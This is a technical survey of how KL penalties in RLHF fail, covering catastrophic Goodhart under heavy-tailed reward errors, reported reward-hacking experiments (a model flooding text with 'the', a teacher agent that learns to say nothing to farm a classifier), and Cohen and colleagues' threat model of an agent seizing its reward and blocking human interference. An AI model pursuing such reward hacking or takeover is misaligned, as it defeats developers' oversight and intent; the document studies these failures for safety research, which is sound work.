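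In their pessimistic version of RLHF, Hahami and colleagues use separate coefficients to control how far the policy may move from π0 and how far an adversary may move from the agent's beliefs about the reward. They set the two equal for simplicity, but stress that they can differ. Ordinary RLHF has only the first coefficient, because a reward model that outputs a single score provides no distribution to which the second could apply.

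Even when the errors fall within the set, the guarantee is only a minimum for true reward, so the trained policy can still be worse than π0. At β = 1 in the trick example, the limit allows a reward model that underrates ordinary responses by 1 point and overrates the trick by 6.4. The true reward is then 1 for ordinary responses and −1.4 for responses with the trick. The trained policy uses the trick 13% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.69. This is well above the guaranteed 0.14 but below π0's average of 1.00.

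## Why heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the KL penalty

The guarantee from the adversary game does not cover heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from π0 arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than π0. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

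The work began as a series of forum posts. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Kwa and Thomas asked what happens to the quality of an AI system's research plans as one selects for ever higher ratings from a human rater. Readers objected to several assumptions, and a later post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), replaced selection with the KL penalty used in RLHF. The paper combines both approaches.

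### Large errors for almost no divergence

By Theorem 1, if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0 there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) below ε.

The proof constructs P from Q, the distribution of reward error under π0, shifted so that its mean is 0. Given a number c and a threshold t larger than c, let q be the probability under Q of an error above t. The proof raises this probability from q to c/t and lowers the total probability of all other errors to 1 − c/t, keeping relative probabilities within each group the same.

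Errors above t average more than t, so they add more than (c/t) × t = c to the new mean. The average of the other errors tends to 0 as t grows, because Q has mean 0. So the mean of P is at least c in the limit.

All errors in a group have the same probability ratio, so the divergence has just two terms:

KL(P ‖ Q) = (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)] + (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q].

The first term tends to 0 because 1 − c/t and 1 − q both tend to 1. The second is smaller than (c/t) · log(1/q) because c/t is below 1. By the definition of a heavy tail, q exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) is less than at, so the second term is less than ac. Since we can make a as small as we like, the divergence tends to 0. We can choose any c, so the mean can exceed any M.

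Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and take c = 10. Errors above t then average 1.5t, so the average error rises by about 15 points whatever the threshold. The divergence needed for that rise keeps falling:

| Threshold t | Share of π0's responses above t | New share | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
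| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

If errors had a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a rise of 15 points would take 112.5 nats.

A larger c raises the average error more. With t at one million and c at 1,000, the average error rises by 1,500 points at a KL divergence of 0.034 nats. Even at β = 1,000, the KL penalty subtracts only about 34 points. The same construction works for any β, so no choice of β gives the penalised objective a maximum.

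The theorem covers power-law tails such as 1/t³ and also thinner ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the tail exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. A rule picks the largest of n draws with probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded, while the average value picked grows without limit.

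For these thinner tails, though, the errors that can raise the average with little KL divergence are extremely improbable under π0. With θ = 1/2, setting t at 10,000 and c at 10 raises the average error by about 10 points and adds 0.09 nats of KL divergence, but π0 would produce an error as large as t only about once in 10⁴³ responses.

### From reward values to language models

Theorem 1 applies to distributions of numbers, but a developer trains a policy over texts. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by the same factor as in Theorem 1, which depends only on the response's reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A language model can in principle produce any distribution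 over responses by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

This step requires that the text change only by the addition of the chosen token and that the reward depend only on the finished text. Both conditions hold for a model that writes a single response. The proof does not cover an agent whose environment responds unpredictably, because the agent's policy cannot then produce every possible probability distribution over outcomes.

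Theorem 2 shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average of V, and that average returns to its value under π0 as KL tends to 0. This follows from the change-of-measure inequality in the previous section, with V in place of X. If V averages 0 under π0, the term β log E_π0[exp(V/β)] is finite for large β and tends to 0 as β grows, so we can choose β to make it tiny. A small enough divergence then makes the other term, β · KL(π ‖ π0), tiny too.

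Corollary 1 combines these results to show that if true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose divergence approaches zero while their proxy reward goes to infinity and their true reward approaches a value no higher than π0's. For example, if true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy 0.0024 nats from π0 can improve average true reward by at most 0.07 points, although its average error may have risen by 15.

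This argument holds even if errors depend on quality, but it requires the true reward to be light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that if the true reward is heavy-tailed, it could even fall to minus infinity.

One reader of the 2023 post thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for a policy that is only as good as it was before training, and worried that a company might take the result as reassurance that RLHF does no harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes the reply that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill when it learns a new one, and that a model no better aligned than its pretrained version would be a bad result for a developer who was relying on RLHF to align it. Both points are reasonable, but "catastrophic" here means only that the policy fails to improve.

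### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems prove that these policies exist, but not that reinforcement learning would find one. Kwa and colleagues say it probably would not under a fixed penalty. They think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true reward could grow as well.

A policy that differs from π0 in only one response out of 10,000 would be hard to recognise from samples. A reader of the 2024 post pointed out that training could hardly learn such behaviour without trying it, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out in the training logs. Kwa accepted this and changed the post to call detection "difficult" instead of "impossible". The remaining worry was that future training methods might be more opaque, for instance if an agent rehearsed situations internally, where developers could not see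 the rewards.

The example supports the objection. A training run that drew two million responses from π0, as many as Ziegler and colleagues' reward model scored, would typically find about one error above 126. It would almost certainly miss the errors above 100,000 that make the divergence negligible. Best-of-n sampling has the same limitation, since it can choose only from responses it has drawn. With the 1/t³ tail, taking the best of 1,000 raises the average error by about 12 points at a divergence of 5.9 nats, a much smaller increase per nat than the 0.0024-nat policy achieves. Zhang and colleagues likewise prove that the reward of best-of-n grows only as a power of log n for tails of the form exp(−x^θ).

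Training can reach extreme errors if the reward increases gradually on the way to them. Kwa and colleagues show this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial error, a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to keep KL near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They caution that the result depends on the training settings, and that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented it.

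Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. A stronger reward model stood in for true reward. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from π0, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Heavy tails may not be the only cause of the collapse. The 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256, so with β unchanged, the penalty also became much weaker relative to high scores.

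Strictly speaking, a language model with a limit on response length cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has finitely many possible responses and one of them has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and it reaches large enough values. Having a maximum reward weakens the theorem. If errors in the example never exceeded a few hundred, a 15-point rise would require a KL divergence of something like 1 nat, rather than one arbitrarily close to zero. But 1 nat is still far below the 112.5 nats needed with normal errors, and well within the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

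### Light tails and independence

In the hopeful case, covered by Theorem 4, quality V and error X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The true reward of the optimal penalised policy then goes to infinity as β falls to zero. V and X must also be independent under π0, which Kwa and colleagues make clear in their discussion but leave out of the formal statement.

When quality V and error X are independent, the result follows from the exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β) before renormalising. The factor exp(X/β) changes only the distribution of errors, so the distribution of quality is the same as it would be with a perfect reward model and the same β. As β falls, the tilt favours higher values of V.

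The theorem also requires thinner tails than the usual definition of "light-tailed" guarantees. Suppose that quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), which counts as light-tailed. For β above 1, the optimal policy has an average quality of 1/β and an average error of β/(β − 1). At β = 1.01, quality has risen by 0.99 points and the average error is 101. At β = 1 or below, no optimal policy exists. Each additional point of average error adds about one nat of KL divergence, or β points of penalty, so larger errors always increase the objective. The limit in Theorem 4 is then undefined, because it requires optimal policies at small β. The theorem holds if both tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

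Exponential errors are still much less dangerous than heavy-tailed ones if developers limit the divergence. With exponential errors, an average error of 101 requires a divergence of about 95 nats, so a cap of 10 nats would rule it out. No cap above zero rules it out when errors have a 1/t³ tail.

### Why a cap could be worse than a penalty

Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when developers cap KL, or adjust β to keep KL near a target, than when they fix β. A cap also limits how much a light-tailed true reward can improve (Theorem 2). They expect the improvement to be close to zero. They explain why with a toy model in which an AI system can adjust how good its responses are, how often it hacks the reward, and how large the error is in each hack.

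Once the policy reaches the KL cap, it can still gain proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme. These hacks are rarer under π0, so the policy must offset the extra divergence by hacking less often or giving up some quality. If hacking already supplies most of the proxy reward, halving its frequency loses almost half the total, while giving up quality loses only a few points.

In the 1/t³ example, suppose that quality is independent of error and normal with standard deviation 1, and that developers cap KL at 0.5 nats. If a policy used all 0.5 nats to improve quality, it would gain 1 point. If it instead used them to favor responses with errors above one million, these would make up about 1.4% of its responses and raise the average proxy reward by about 21,000 points. Moving 0.01 nats from errors to quality would then gain 0.14 points of quality but lose about 400 points of error, so the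 policy that maximizes the proxy reward would use almost none of its KL to improve quality.

A fixed penalty does not create this competition. At β = 1, each nat of KL offsets one point of proxy reward however large the errors are, so improving quality by the full point remains worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues describe a related failure when training maximises a bounded function of the average proxy reward minus KL. Once the average is large, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce KL to zero, which returns quality to π0's level.

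The argument for the fixed penalty assumes that hacked responses are as good as other responses. If they are worthless, a cap can do better, because under a fixed penalty nearly all responses can end up exploiting a large enough error, as with the one-in-a-thousand trick. The 0.5-nat cap would limit errors above one million to 1.4% of responses and leave the rest about as good as π0's. A cap is therefore more likely to prevent training from improving the policy, but a fixed penalty can do much more damage if the responses with extreme scores are bad.

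### Selecting only high scores

The 2023 posts used a simpler model of optimisation, conditioning on U > t, which draws responses from π0 and keeps only those whose proxy reward U exceeds a threshold t. If a fraction p of responses passes, the KL divergence from π0 is log(1/p) nats. The paper keeps this model to check that the problem is not specific to KL.

Theorem 5 assumes that the quality V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average quality of the selected responses returns to π0's average as t goes to infinity.

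A response of quality v passes with probability P(X > t − v). With the 1/t³ tail and a threshold of 1,000, a response 3 points better than average is only 0.9% more likely to pass than an average one, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the same 3 points make a response about 170 billion times more likely to pass. The rest of the proof shows that responses with unusually high or low quality are too rare among the selected responses to affect their average quality.

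Moderate selection can still help. Kwa and colleagues ran simulations that kept the best of up to 65,536 samples, in most cases with quality having twice the standard deviation of error. With normal errors, quality rose steadily with the number of samples. With lognormal or Student t errors, which are heavy-tailed, quality usually rose at first and began to fall after a hundred to a thousand samples. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never rose noticeably.

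Theorem 6 covers errors whose tails fall so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, a condition that normal errors meet but exponential errors do not. If V and X are independent and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses goes to infinity, even if V is heavy-tailed. With errors of tail e^(−x) and standard normal quality, selection improves average quality by only 1 point in the limit, which agrees with the result for the KL penalty as β approaches 1.

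El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Several of these results assume that true reward has thinner tails than error, but a reader of the 2024 post expected both to be extremely heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that low KL would then allow any combination, including infinite quality with finite error or the reverse. If quality and error are independent and samples are selected for a high sum, the one with the heavier tail dominates unless the tails are very similar. If quality had a 1/t² tail and error a 1/t³ tail, quality would account for about 99.9% of sums above 1,000. Kwa expected error to have the heavier tail in practice,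 partly because reward hacking often produces very high scores. The 2024 post mentions exploits of physics simulators that yield values thousands of times larger than normal. The reader concluded that one can predict almost nothing without independence, which is fair for average true reward when both tails are heavy.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results, Theorems 4 and 6, require independence, unlike Theorems 1 to 3. A review of the 2023 post called this assumption implausible because a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations it was chosen for and fails elsewhere. For instance, an expert can normally judge a research proposal but may fail completely if it contains "superhumanly clever manipulation".

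*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that the independence assumption is false in real life. More complicated plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate, so large errors and extreme quality would tend to occur together. Some excellent plans may be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. In the discussion, Kwa defended independence as a reasonable starting point because some features of a plan make it good, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise its rating without improving it.

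*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the sequel with the proofs, shows that if errors are independent of quality, selecting for a high proxy reward can never push average quality below π0's average, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass the selection threshold. Without independence, selecting on even an unbiased proxy, whose errors average 0 at every level of quality, can drive average quality to minus infinity. In the paper's example, bad responses have errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative and that grow rapidly in size as quality falls, so the highest scores go to terrible responses that happened to receive a huge positive error.

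This problem can also occur when errors have thin tails. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy score, which is quality plus error, is therefore unbiased, and its errors have thin tails at every level of quality. Yet nearly all very high scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, because responses with quality above 1 have no error to raise their scores. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of responses above it approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, average quality stops improving, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors had the same variance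 but were independent of quality.

The same failure occurs under a KL penalty. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy has an average quality of 0.49, compared with 2 if the errors had been independent. At β = 0.1, the figures are 0.89 and 10. The difference arises because this reward model is perfectly accurate on the best responses. The example first appeared in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which concludes that success with independent errors can come "for the wrong reason", since good responses win partly because the reward model overrates them as much as it overrates mediocre ones.

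Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two other kinds of dependence. When quality and error are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, selecting for the proxy continues to improve quality, whatever the correlation between quality and error. The exponential tilt gives a similar result for jointly normal variables under a KL penalty. It changes average quality by Cov(V, U)/β, so quality falls only if it is negatively correlated with the proxy on π0's responses, which developers could detect by checking a sample. The footnote's proxy fails despite being positively correlated with quality, so a positive correlation is reassuring only if the normal model also holds for extreme scores.

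Their other case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when quality is lowest. Quality starts with an average of 1 and cannot go below 0, and selection drives it towards 0. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, because in their model a large error is stronger evidence of low quality when such errors are rarer. With a threshold of 100, average quality is about 0.0001 if the error has a 1/x² tail and about 0.000001 if it has a 1/x³ tail.

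The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, yet OpenAI researchers had seen true reward fall during optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error and the true reward are not independent. Responses with large errors may have features that raise the score but make the response worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a more powerful search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

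## When the reference policy is only an imitation of a trusted one

The failures that Kwa and colleagues describe mostly require extreme rewards. Cohen and colleagues raise an objection that holds even if every reward lies between 0 and 1. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference policy π0, but designers want it to act like people they trust, or at least like people who would avoid the disasters the designers fear. π0 only imitates such people. A good imitation can still give a little probability to behaviour that none of them would show, and reinforcement learning can find and amplify that behaviour.

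### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Let τ be the policy that the trusted people follow. Imitation training makes KL(τ ‖ π0) small. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, from a course that accompanies the RLHF textbook, that this direction of the divergence averages over the training data. Training therefore penalizes an imitator heavily for missing something that the people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. The KL penalty instead keeps KL(π ‖ π0) small, and this divergence averages over the trained policy's outputs.

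Proposition 1 shows that both of these can be tiny while KL(π ‖ τ), the trained policy's divergence from the trusted people, is infinite. Suppose the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ π0) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A trained policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty. Yet it sometimes presses the button, which has zero probability under τ, so KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. If the imitator pressed the button one time in a million, KL(τ ‖ π0) would be even smaller, but KL(π ‖ τ) would still be infinite.

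Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of a behavior from 1% to 100% while adding only 4.6 nats of KL divergence. The KL penalty's protection therefore depends on how much probability a good imitator gives to things people would never do.

### An ideal imitator in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues answer this for an idealised learner, a Bayesian mixture. It starts with a set of models ν, each of which predicts a person's next action a from the history h so far. Each model has a prior weight, and the weight grows or shrinks according to how well the model predicts the actions that people take. The imitator's own prediction is the weighted average

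π0(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(a | h).

They use Solomonoff induction, a mixture that includes every model a computer program can express. A model whose program is n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so a program 10 bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The description length of something, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces or computes it.

Now suppose that an event E occurs for the first time. One of their examples is reaching a point where the next action will probably send an email to the White House. A model in which people carry on as usual after E and a model in which they do something completely different fit the past actions equally well. The imitator's only basis for favoring the first model is that its program is shorter.

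Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. Let π* be a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. For every model ν, there is another model ν′ that copies ν until E occurs and then follows π*. The program for ν′ is longer than the program for ν by at most

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(c) bits.

K(U) is the description length of the reward function, and K(E) is that of the event. The constant d covers the code for a search over policies, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The number c is the search's threshold for a good enough policy. It equals the target reward times the probability the mixture gives to the history so far. The target can be any value below the maximum, so one can usually choose a target that makes c short to write down.

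Before E, ν and ν′ make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. Each ν′ keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its ν. Since the weights of all the models sum to one, the models that switch to π* have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total when E occurs. The imitator then gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it, and so

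KL(π* ‖ π0) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats.

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.) The bound does not depend on the safety of the people or the length of the agent's remaining life. A policy can incur the KL penalty once, when it switches to π*, and follow π* from then on.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that near-maximal reward is dangerous. They have in mind an agent that could take control of its own reward, set it to the maximum and stop people from interfering. If such unsafe strategies are the only way to get nearly all the reward, a safe KL limit must rule them out, and Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on that limit.

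With Δ at 30 bits, the imitator on its own would switch to π* with a probability of about one in a billion, but a reward maximiser could make the switch certain with a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced learner trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. This is compatible with Theorem 1, where the danger comes from maximising reward on top of the imitator.

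How much the theorem matters in practice depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but a KL budget of 10 nats is only 14.4 bits. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh would also use up KL on the switch every time. The theorem is more worrying for an agent with one long history, because even a strict allowance per action adds up. At 0.1 nats per action, the agent could accumulate 1,000 nats over 10,000 actions.

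### Why more data hardly helps

A larger training set makes the imitator more accurate, but under the bound it does little to justify a looser KL limit. More data matters in the bound only because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

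Cohen and colleagues' proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step. A history between 10^12 and 10^13 steps long has never reached step 10^13, and that number takes only slightly more information to describe than 13 does. Squaring the length of the history doubles the exponent, which adds about one bit to the description and 0.7 nats to the safe limit. Until the event happens, the agent can copy π0 without using any of its budget. Any other simple event that has not happened before would also work, and they point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

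They also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, and do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Under a cap on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when π0 is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A cap of 0.1 would let the agent put a tenth of its probability on pure reward maximisation. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any outcome impossible under π0 stays impossible.

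### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward after the reply. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

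They first tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a workable coefficient. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a hard KL cap into the policy network, which set how much of the episode's remaining KL budget to use at each token. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

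With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these scores in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make the silence reliable, but it still used most of that budget to move towards silence.

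Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

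These results show that a flawed reward can make behaviour worse under a fairly tight cap. Cohen and colleagues need a further argument to attribute this to the imitation. If a policy always does something that another policy does less than once in 22,000 times (about e^10), its KL divergence from that policy is more than 10 nats. They think it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to lines such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates.

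This is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may also contain blank worksheets and damaged transcripts. The inference is also weaker because the 10-nat agents were not reliably silent. A policy that showed a one-in-22,000 behaviour in half of its conversations could be as little as 4.3 nats from the real distribution. The guess is safer for the 20-nat agents, which were more consistent, but a 20-nat budget would allow behaviour as rare as one in 485 million.

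Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not test the whole theory. In the theorem, the bad policy has a short description because maximising reward is a simple goal, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment does illustrate that an agent can redirect a text predictor into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

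The agents accumulated most of their KL divergence from Mixtral in the first few exchanges. After several empty replies, Mixtral assigns high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. The average per token is therefore low, because hundreds of tokens with little divergence follow one large departure.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a lower average KL per token would make the agent look more like the base model. They retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A larger share of the longer episode came after the switch.

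They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL. A seemingly strict average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough to make a behaviour certain even if its probability under the reference policy is one in 5 × 10²¹. The standard penalty already applies to the total, but it would be a mistake to judge safety by the average or to let the allowed KL grow in proportion to the length of the text.

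In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Johnston compared the result to adversarial images, where a small change to a picture can make a classifier give almost any answer. Defences against such images can combine views at several scales, and Johnston suggested similarly penalising text that looks abnormal either token by token or in a high-level summary. The silent teacher might stand out in a summary even where each new line is predictable. Johnston said the idea still needed testing.

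### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a minimum, a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. If the kept models disagree, these minimums sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

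In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the travel agent. At one point, the probabilities its top models gave for one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

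The guarantee follows from the minimum. If the true demonstrator τ is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than τ does. With π_α as this imitator, it follows that

KL(π ‖ π_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ).

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted people, which the ordinary penalty could not ensure. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is its prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99%.

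Under this rule, models that switch to π* after a new event can't add probability to reward-maximising actions, as they would in an average. Because the rule takes a minimum, they can only reduce the probability of other actions. If such a model has enough weight to be in the top set, the imitator asks for help after the event.

The imitator needs help wherever its models disagree, so it could end up asking constantly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so requests must become rarer over time. Their bound on this sum is too loose to be useful in practice, exceeding 10^50 in the restaurant example. Disagreement also uses up the KL budget of an agent that acts without asking. If the top models leave a 10% probability of asking for help at every token, such an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least 27 nats over 256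 tokens.

Nobody can yet build the imitator for a language model, because it would have to track a posterior over a vast set of programs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is one of the candidate models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Choosing α requires an estimate of the demonstrator's prior weight.

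### Computable relatives and remaining doubts

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method with the same logic that can run on existing models. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but does not need to identify them. It draws a response from one model at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

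Kalai and colleagues tested the sampler on images, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the sampler never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with four attempts it never abstained. This was an easy case, since both ordinary sources were the same image model and the third put all its probability on a single picture. They warn that the probability distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the sampler would nearly always abstain.

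With one attempt, the sampler gives each response the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which is never more than the average over the safe models. The sampler could therefore serve as a reference policy with the same kind of guarantee as the pessimistic imitator. Low overlap would then give every policy a large KL penalty, including safe policies.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to the harm an action might do. They search for cautious but plausible hypotheses and use them to derive bounds for rejecting dangerous actions. They leave open how to turn these bounds into practical guardrails.

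Even a perfect version of the remedy would hold an AI system near what people might do. In the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that this fails when people want something done that they could not do themselves. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to judge the steps that led to it. Another commenter replied that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection and claim only that their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

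It is also unclear how closely real models resemble the idealised learner. Language models do not maintain a posterior over programs, and the theorem carries over only if they share the learner's preference for short descriptions. One constructed task with a weak agent cannot establish that they do. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues still call existing systems too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

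The same abstract states that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, which is no longer true. Lambert lists several 2026 training recipes that omit the penalty for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In one of Lambert's own projects, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. Without the penalty, the training objective no longer includes π0, so a better imitator would not make the model safer through that objective.

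## Replacing KL with a stricter divergence

Instead of changing π0, as Cohen and colleagues do, other researchers change the penalty. They agree that a policy should stay near π0 but think KL divergence is too lenient because it depends only on the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/π0(y). For example, making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain adds only twice as many nats to the KL divergence as making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain.

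The main alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1.

Making the one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain gives a χ² divergence of 999, and making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain gives 999,999. (Some papers define χ² as half this amount.) KL divergence never exceeds log(1 + χ²), so a small χ² guarantees a small KL, but χ² can be very large even when KL is small.

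### How much error each limit lets through

Any limit on divergence bounds the errors under π only if we assume something about the errors under π0. The KL bound assumes that the errors have finite exponential moments under π0, which rules out heavy tails.

Chi-squared needs much less. Write w for the ratio π/π0, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the error under π0. Since w averages 1 under π0,

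E_π[X] − μ = E_π0[(w − 1)(X − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. These are √χ² for w − 1 and σ for X − μ, so

E_π[X] ≤ μ + σ√χ².

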